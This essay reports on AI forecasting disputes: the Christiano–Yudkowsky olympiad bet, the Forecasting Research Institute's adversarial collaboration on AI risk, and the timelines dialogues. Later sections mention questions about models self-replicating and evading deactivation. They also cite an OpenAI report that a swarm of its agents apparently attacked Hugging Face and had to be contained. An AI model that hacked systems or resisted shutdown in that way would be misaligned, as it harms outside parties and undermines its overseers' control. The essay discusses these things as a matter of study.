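Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. Christiano measured the stake in bits of epistemic credit, the extra weight that observers should give to the forecaster who put the higher probability on what happened. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally. By Bayes' rule, after the event she should trust them in proportion to the probabilities they gave it. The logarithm of that ratio, to base 2, is the credit in bits, so one bit doubles a forecaster's relative weight. Treating Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%:

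Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI wins gold, that is log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit of evidence for Yudkowsky. If none does, that is log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits of evidence for Christiano.

The observer would trust Yudkowsky over Christiano by 67% to 33% after a gold medal, but would trust Christiano by only 52% to 48% without one. These stakes look lopsided but are fair, because both men thought gold was unlikely. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits of evidence in his favor (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04.

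An observer needs about 3.3 bits of evidence to trust one man ten times as much as the other. At those averages, she would need roughly 70 or 80 independent questions. Christiano knew that one bet was not enough and wrote that a bigger portfolio would be better.

A commenter objected that even one bit was far too much, because neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by perhaps 1.05 after a gold medal, and Christiano's by 1.005 otherwise. Christiano mostly conceded the point, moving the passage about doubling weights into a footnote and adding that it would be reasonable not to update much in either direction. He pointed out that observers already had other evidence about both men, and that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

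### The result

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both models had solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which put them exactly at the threshold for gold.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists the subject of each problem, with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team:

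| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Under the rule Christiano had written down, the hardest problem was problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In either of those cases, it was problem 3. Neither exception applied in 2025, so the hardest problem was problem 6, which both models had failed to solve.

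The rule also mattered in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof system solved problem 6 and reached a silver-medal score. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof did not solve it. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the time limit. Christiano lost on the gold medal but was right that AI would not solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests.

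He had said in advance that if an AI won gold, his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden one, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both would rise somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. That result alone should have raised his probability of a hard takeoff to somewhere between 30% and 50%.

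These figures also imply that he would have learned little from winning the bet. If gold had an 8% chance and would raise his estimate from 30% to 50%, then by the rule about expected evidence, the absence of gold should lower it to only about 28%.

### Whether the bet is settled

Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about the outcome as soon as OpenAI made its announcement. One thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards, and another thought it did.

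The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a foolish obstacle in 2021. He said his 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Neither company had released its model before the contest. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025), a prediction market that required some public access, resolved to no.

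In a comment on Manifold before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained what would make him concede. He would accept formal proofs, which a computer can check, as well as proofs in ordinary language. He did not require the system to be open source. The company had to choose its system before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The system could generate many candidate proofs as long as it picked one to submit, but it had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and partial credit didn't count. He expected companies to grade their own answers and would accept their grades if they looked defensible.

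These conditions dealt with most of the complaints that followed. OpenAI had asked three former medallists to grade its proofs instead of working with the IMO, but the IMO's coordinators graded Google's, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simply comparing AI systems with students when companies had not disclosed their methods beforehand. For example, a team whose leader submits only its best attempts will do better than a student working alone. The bet allowed a system to choose among its attempts, so this objection doesn't affect it, though it is a good reason not to rank the models among the human contestants.

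Christiano and Yudkowsky had never agreed on whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of the year. Some traders on Manifold hoped that a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano told them that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. The exact deadline stopped mattering when the companies announced their results within a week of the exams.

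Yudkowsky won by Christiano's stated conditions, but neither man seems to have published a statement settling the bet. The main Manifold market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported second-hand that it had resolved that way "with Paul confirming". Christiano does not appear to have said whether he made the updates he had promised.

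### What it showed about takeoff

Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. There was almost no past trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in the area, so a surprise there would not refute his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Other questions would have tested that claim better, but the two had not found one they disagreed on.

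The 2025 problems made the result even less informative. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argued that five of them were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five or more problems with a difficulty rating of 25 or below. In May 2025 Google had reported that a version of its Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that the new models' ability lay between "medium" and "brutal", and that their real advance was in reliability. Each model had one attempt at submitting each proof, and all five of its proofs were free of gaps. This reliability is useful, but it isn't the sudden new ability that Yudkowsky's view allows for.

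A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest noticed the problem with the bet's terms in 2022. He thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points at the 2015 olympiad without being remotely able to solve the hard combinatorics problem. The winners in 2025 were general language models, but they also scored 35 points without solving the hard combinatorics problem. Christiano had also realised that a gold medal depended heavily on luck, since AI had four chances to meet an easy set of problems. Partly for that reason, he had put the probability of gold at twice that of solving the hardest problem.

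Progress up to the contest looks fairly smooth. Google's systems went from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, a gain of one problem, though under a much stricter time limit. OpenAI and Google reached the same score in the same week, and Harmonic, a smaller company whose model writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems. Christiano expects this kind of close competition in a crowded field. However, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that a small team had got its result from a research idea that few people believed in, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Counting this as evidence for either side would require knowing how much the idea contributed compared with extra computing power.

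The result is better evidence about timelines, meaning how soon powerful AI will arrive, than about whether progress will be smooth. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected four years earlier. His main fear had been that a more traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year with a low threshold, but the winners were language models in a year with a high one. So luck alone doesn't explain his error. But fast progress can still be smooth. A reader who came back to Christiano's post after the result had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were", and recalled that people used to conflate slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

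### Other bets and the objections to betting

Agreeing on terms in advance doesn't always prevent a quarrel. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor that AI image generators would learn to combine several objects correctly in one picture. Vitor conceded in 2025, but according to *Open Thread 390* he complained that Alexander had slightly shifted the terms to get around the models' limitations. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, called Alexander's victory post a "straw man" that did not fully engage with the case that current methods cannot master such combinations. Naming a judge beforehand helps with complaints like Vitor's. In early 2023 another LessWrong user bet Michael Vassar $500, at even odds, that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2026, and they chose a third person to settle any disagreement about the result. The user appears to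 have won, based on the July 2025 scores.

Someone can also publish the terms of a bet and wait for an opponent. In April 2022 a LessWrong post made "a concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines", meaning people who expected human-level AI soon. An open offer avoids the kind of search Christiano and Yudkowsky went through, but whoever writes the terms will naturally choose questions they feel safe betting on.

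Long bets also tie up money. One trader who bet against an AI gold in 2022 thought the price was very good but expected the stake to be locked up for years. If a correct bet returns 10% after four years, a savings account would have earned more, so prices on distant questions may not reflect what people believe. Manifold's staff suggested small interest-free loans, loans against the value of long-term bets, and side markets on what the price would be in a few months. Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided the problem by betting only credit for being right, although people have less reason to be careful when no money is at stake.

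A more serious difficulty is that nobody can collect on a bet after a catastrophe. Shah had encountered this problem in 2021, when he withdrew an offer to bet with Yudkowsky. Christiano tried to avoid it by proposing a bet on economic growth. He gave more than a 25% chance that, before 2045, the world would have four consecutive years of growth above 10% caused by automation. Yudkowsky would win once catastrophe seemed too close for four such years to happen first. Christiano admitted that paying out only just before the catastrophe, and on somewhat arbitrary conditions, was unsatisfying.

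The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. Suppose Ruth's 73% and Omar's 22% were their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe within ten years that would leave nobody to repay a debt. Omar gives Ruth $100 now, and she promises him $400 in ten years if the world is still there. Ruth expects to repay $108 on average (0.27 × $400), and Omar expects to receive $312 (0.78 × $400). If either could otherwise earn or borrow at 7% a year, $100 would become $197 in ten years, so both expect to gain from the bet. If Ruth promised only $200, Omar would expect $156 and would do better to invest the money elsewhere.

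The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this type with Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If Caplan collects, he earns about 5.5% a year above inflation. An investor could hope for a similar return from shares, so the bet is weaker evidence of his beliefs than the doubled stake suggests. Such bets also depend on the pessimist being able and willing to repay, and they appeal only to a pessimist who has a use for the money now.

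People can bet on earlier events instead, but those bets may be less relevant to the dispute, as happened with the olympiad. Christiano's answer was to make many bets and expect each one to undermine a theory only slightly. He also wrote down how much a gold medal would change his view on takeoff, so readers could judge the olympiad's relevance before they knew who had won the bet. A critic who thought the medal irrelevant could have said so in 2022, when they would still have risked being wrong.

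## An eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks looking for questions that might change each other's minds. This was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents jointly design tests or questions to settle their disagreement. Unlike the MIRI conversations, it recorded each participant's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, both before and after. The median fell from 25% to 20% among the more worried half and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk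 debates*, appeared in the December 2025 issue of Risk Analysis.

### The gap that a tournament exposed

FRI had found the disagreement in an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters discussed threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and others were superforecasters. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For catastrophes caused by AI, a wider category, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. FRI rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

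Readers thought the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who build robot arms. Peter McCluskey, a participant, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled that discussion dwindled over the months. FRI designed the 2023 study partly to find out whether stronger advocates and more time would make a difference.

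### How the study worked

FRI chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

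The study defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which the world's population stays below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI took control but left billions of people alive would not count.

FRI asked participants to spend three to ten hours a week on the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours in total, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk. Participants debated mostly in writing on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.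 Moderators joined most of these calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange became combative.

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be after a "yes". FRI calculated the estimate after a "no" from these answers, using the rule that a person's current estimate must equal the average of their estimates after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely each answer is.

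### What changed in eight weeks

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, before | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher figure at the end than the most worried sceptic. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, so the group's mean fell even though its median rose. (A sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.)

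In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and one participant went from 60% to 30% partly because of the change in public attitudes that followed. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. So at least half of the people who lowered their estimates did so because of the news. FRI had no control group that followed the same news without the discussions, so it can't say how many of the others would have moved anyway.

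Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments, might expect different things by 2030, might expect different things in the longer run, or might disagree about something more fundamental than AI.

### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the study, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing every last person is very hard, and that the case for alarm was mostly theory. The concerned participants gave much the same list when they described the sceptics' case. When the sceptics described the concerned participants' case, they said that AI was improving faster than expected, that alignment is a hard technical problem, and that competition may make developers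 careless.

The sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left one out, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which one concerned participant had described as the basic difference between the camps. The omission matters because people can reach very different estimates of the risk just by choosing which outcome needs the long list of conditions. Suppose someone lists five independent things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and gives each an 80% chance. The risk is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If they instead list five independent things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and give each an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 33% and the risk is about 67%.

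Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that the two sides understood each other "moderate" in the body of the report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. Most participants on both sides were satisfied with their opponents, but three of the 11 concerned participants were not, and some people complained that the other group misunderstood them. FRI also never asked participants directly whether they felt understood. The study does fairly well at ruling out the simplest version of the complaint about the tournament, that superforecasters would become worried once they had properly heard the arguments, because these sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and hardly changed their views.

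### How to measure a crux

To compare cruxes, FRI needed to measure how much the answer to a question would matter. A startling event is a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen, and a likely event is a poor crux if it would change nobody's mind. Value of information combines the two. It is the amount by which a person expects the answer to change their belief about the ultimate question, U, which here was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For a possible crux C:

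Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D measures the size of a change from an old probability q to a new one p, using logarithms to base 10:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the credit someone who now believes p would expect to lose by still forecasting q. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked the same kind of credit on the olympiad, though they counted it in bits. FRI chose logarithms because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

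In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, so she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't.

D(28%, 20%) = 0.0080, and D(15.7%, 20%) = 0.0027.
0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

An oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 on this scale, so her question is worth about 2% of the maximum, which was typical of the best questions in the study. The logarithmic scale makes moderate changes look small. On average, the question would move Alice's estimate by 5.6 percentage points and the oracle would move it by 32, so by that measure the question is about 17% as good.

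Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should be once they know the answer. FRI measures the gap between two probabilities, a and b, by adding D in both directions, and then compares the present gap with the average future one:

Gap(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)
Value of discrimination = gap now − (w × gap after a yes + (1 − w) × gap after a no)

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(C), found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the two should converge, and a negative one means they should move further apart.

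### The best crux and its 1.2 points

The most promising question for bringing the groups together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. The question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild". FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and this question was the most promising for 49 of them. The runner-up was the most promising for seven.

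FRI illustrates the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom it calls Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise weight is 22.2%. On FRI's scale the gap is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no:

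0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466, which is about 5.4% less than 0.493.

Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall of about 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.48. (Averaging the differences in the table gives a fall of about 1.0.) Nearly all of the fall comes from the chance that METR finds nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried. If METR does find these abilities, Blake and Yael will move further apart, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake will hardly react.

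Yael has no reason to expect this convergence. By her own probabilities, her estimate will still average 22.9%, as the rule about expected evidence requires. By Blake's probabilities, it will fall to about 21.1% on average, because he thinks a yes is less likely. The formula gives a reduction only because it averages her probabilities and Blake's. More generally, if two people agree on how likely a yes is, the answer can't bring them closer on average, whatever they think it means.

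A question can therefore close a large gap only if the two people disagree strongly about the answer and roughly agree about what each answer would mean. The report describes an imaginary pair who meet both conditions. One puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and below 1% if it did not. They differ only because one gives that event a 1% chance and the other gives it 44%. Learning the answer would remove over 99% of their disagreement. The METR question met the first condition, since the median sceptic gave a yes a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. But a yes would have raised the median sceptic's risk estimate only to 1%.

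Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a question that does much better. They argue that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to close much of the gap, because if one existed "they would already disagree less". This is plausible for questions about the next few years, where both sides can look at the same trends and where the tournament's two groups often agreed. But two people can keep disagreeing about a decisive question until the evidence arrives, so the argument is not a proof. Ruth and Omar's original crux, whether good behaviour under supervision would last, would be such a question, though no one can expect to settle it by 2030.

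### What else would change their minds

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The next table shows, for some of the highest-ranked questions, the median chance of a yes answer and the value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Question for 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Value, concerned | Value, sceptics |
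|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tournament's median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved? | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two of the US, China, the EU and Russia be in a declared war for at least a year? | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Will METR or a similar project find the three dangerous abilities? | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
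| Will leading superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |

The five alignment researchers were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, and all except Nanda had taken part in the MIRI conversations. If three of them halved their estimates, the median estimate among concerned participants would drop to 6%, while the sceptics' median would not change. One sceptic explained that if these researchers' reasoning did not convince him now, he was not sure he should follow them when they changed their minds. The answer to this question would probably widen the gap between the groups. Participants presumably expected people whose judgement they trusted to change their minds only for a good reason, and were not planning to defer to anyone.

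Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI models before release. Sometimes the wording was the problem. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important to the main dispute, but they found no value in a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations were easy to produce.

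When FRI picked the best question for each person separately, the median value rose to 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. For a concerned participant whose estimate was 25%, a question worth 5.3% could be about an event with a one-in-five chance of happening that would lower their estimate to about 6%. So participants could often name something that would change their own mind considerably, but it would seldom also move an opponent, which fits Lewis's argument that shared cruxes are rare.

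### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more when FRI asked about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 someone would build AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median forecast that at least one of these would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked this out as one of the study's most thought-provoking results.

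The two groups spread the danger over time very differently:

| Period in which a bad outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole.)

FRI also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics' late date seemed to conflict with the 90% chance they gave of powerful AI by 2100, so FRI interviewed three sceptics. The interviewees expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and thought physical abilities would take much longer than cognitive ones.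 The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

This agreement is real but limited. The groups disagreed most sharply about whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, with a median probability of 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics. The thousand-year question combines that scenario with much milder ones, and nobody has a record of forecasting over such a period. The dispute is also not just about whether a few people would survive, since the medians were still 32% and 1% when FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The result does show that the sceptics didn't think AI was safe. Several called their own figures worryingly high, and one wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of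 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

The long-run questions also showed that participants disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for AI risk, an issue that debates about AI and the economy tend to skip. FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the sceptics. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had kept powerful AI under control.

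### Different standards of evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement was not about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and detailed theories about the future usually fail, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar argument in 2008, when they could not agree on which past events AI resembled.

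There is less evidence for this explanation than for the others. It comes from what participants wrote while arguing about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did not test how they reason about anything else. A reader of FRI's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, in which case the preference might be special pleading. Another reader suggested that the preference came from the position the group was defending. Someone who predicts a break with all previous history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the past.

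The first reader accepted this but did not think it helped the concerned side. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to move a group with excellent forecasting records even to 1% or 2%. The reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by becoming more worried, while AI safety researchers may be attached to a belief that makes their work extraordinarily important. That is a fair reason to give weight to the sceptics' response, but how much weight depends on whether skill at forecasting elections and wars a year ahead carries over to forecasting a new technology decades ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone forecasts technological change well that far ahead.

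### Objections to the study

Twenty-two people are too few to represent AI researchers or forecasters, and most of the crux rankings could easily have been different with other participants. FRI says it kept the groups small to get more time from each person. It picked participants because they disagreed strongly, and it chose sceptics who still put the risk of extinction below 1% after months of arguing about it in the tournament. These sceptics may be unusually hard to persuade, so the study may underestimate how much the same eight weeks would change the mind of someone with less settled views.

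The role of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, deserves some suspicion. Its staff recommended concerned participants and background reading, and one of the outside specialists who answered the sceptics' questions came from there, partly in response to the complaint that the tournament had lacked good advocates. Any resulting bias should have helped the concerned side, yet the sceptics barely changed their minds.

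The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong could not tell what "evading deactivation" required in the METR question. It might mean only that when someone deletes one copy of a system, the others start a replacement, or it might mean breaking into secure computing centres and running there, which the reader thought would take a human team of engineers. Participants who pictured different events would give different answers even if they agreed about everything else. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people who already fear AI will tend to imagine more alarming ways for a question to resolve yes.

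Participants' answers could be unstable. FRI asked what they would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When FRI asked participants to think for an hour about a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants were also poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned group often said new AI policies would make little difference to their views, but three of its members then became less worried because of the political response to GPT-4.

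The concerned group's median fell five points in two months, about four times the convergence expected from the METR question by 2030. The cruxes covered only what participants thought would change their minds, and some changed their minds for other reasons. FRI has published its data and code as *adversarial-collab* and invites readers to propose questions that score better.

### The questions since 2023

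FRI cannot settle most of the leading questions before 2030. Two of them are about what superforecasters will think that year. No two of the four powers in the war question had declared war on each other by October 2026. METR does not appear to have announced that any model has all three abilities in the METR question, and a "no" cannot be confirmed until the deadline.

Another of the sceptics' high-ranking questions is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million, after the system has shown "power-seeking behavior". This question is closer to an answer. Qualifying behaviours include autonomous hacking, and OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that it had moved to contain them. The hacking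 seems to qualify. It is less clear that stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system they run on, and FRI does not seem to have ruled on this. A yes would still make little difference to the dispute, because the median sceptic gave this event a 5% chance and said that it would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%.

FRI does not appear to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, says that a follow-up in September 2025 found that the tournament's superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred. The olympiad forecasts support this finding, since the superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but two companies announced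 gold-medal scores in 2025.

Both groups' forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by ten years and the experts' by five. That should count somewhat against the sceptics in the 2023 study, most of whom were superforecasters, because one of their main reasons for optimism was that AI would take a long time to surpass people in every relevant domain. But it is weaker evidence than it might seem, because participants said that progress in mathematics and coding would hardly affect their estimates of the risk. The sceptics had also given AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%.

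### Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

Participants' views changed little over the eight weeks, but adversarial collaborators elsewhere seldom abandon their views either, so this may not be a failure of the method. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and about 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own. Five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

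These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and nobody who had given up on one responded. The scholars reported their own changes of mind from memory, and Tetlock, who also worked on FRI's study, has long promoted adversarial collaboration. Still, the replies illustrate what success usually looks like. One scholar said the experiments had shown when a collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does. Another found that a choice they had made in analysing the data had partly caused the contradiction between the two sides.

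Both of those scholars learned something from new data. FRI followed much of the survey respondents' advice, such as using neutral moderators and writing down in advance what each result would mean. But psychologists can run an experiment during the project and repeat it under other conditions to find out where each theory works. FRI's participants could only write down how they expected to react to answers, most of which would not be known for seven years.

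## Dialogues on timelines and a joint statement by opponents, 2023 to 2026

Two later exchanges addressed how soon AI will transform the world, a narrower question than whether it will cause a catastrophe. In late 2023 three forecasters whose estimates differed by a factor of ten spent three hours comparing their reasons in writing. Their forecasts have since moved closer together, but they mostly credited new AI systems and company revenue, not each other. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement between people who had published opposed accounts of AI's future. They looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years and couldn't find one.

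### Four years, thirteen or forty

*AI Timelines* is a 2023 conversation on LessWrong, moderated by Habryka, between Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median, the point by which he thought this as likely as not, was 4 years away. Cotra's was 13 years and Erdil's was 40.

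Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same basic method. They estimated how much computing power it would take to train a capable enough AI, then estimated when someone could afford that much. They also allowed for better algorithms and for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson, another researcher, had modeled this last effect, and Kokotajlo recalled that the model had already resolved one of his disagreements with Cotra.

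Most of the remaining disagreement was a matter of degree. Cotra thought language models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and at coping with strange or hostile inputs. Kokotajlo thought a large group of AI agents could make progress anyway, as long as they noticed their mistakes and recovered. Cotra had also expected companies to turn language models into useful products about two years sooner than they did. Kokotajlo admitted that he too had overestimated how quickly AI companies would act, but he thought this added only a few years to the timeline. He expected the companies to use AI engineers themselves long before the rest of the economy did.

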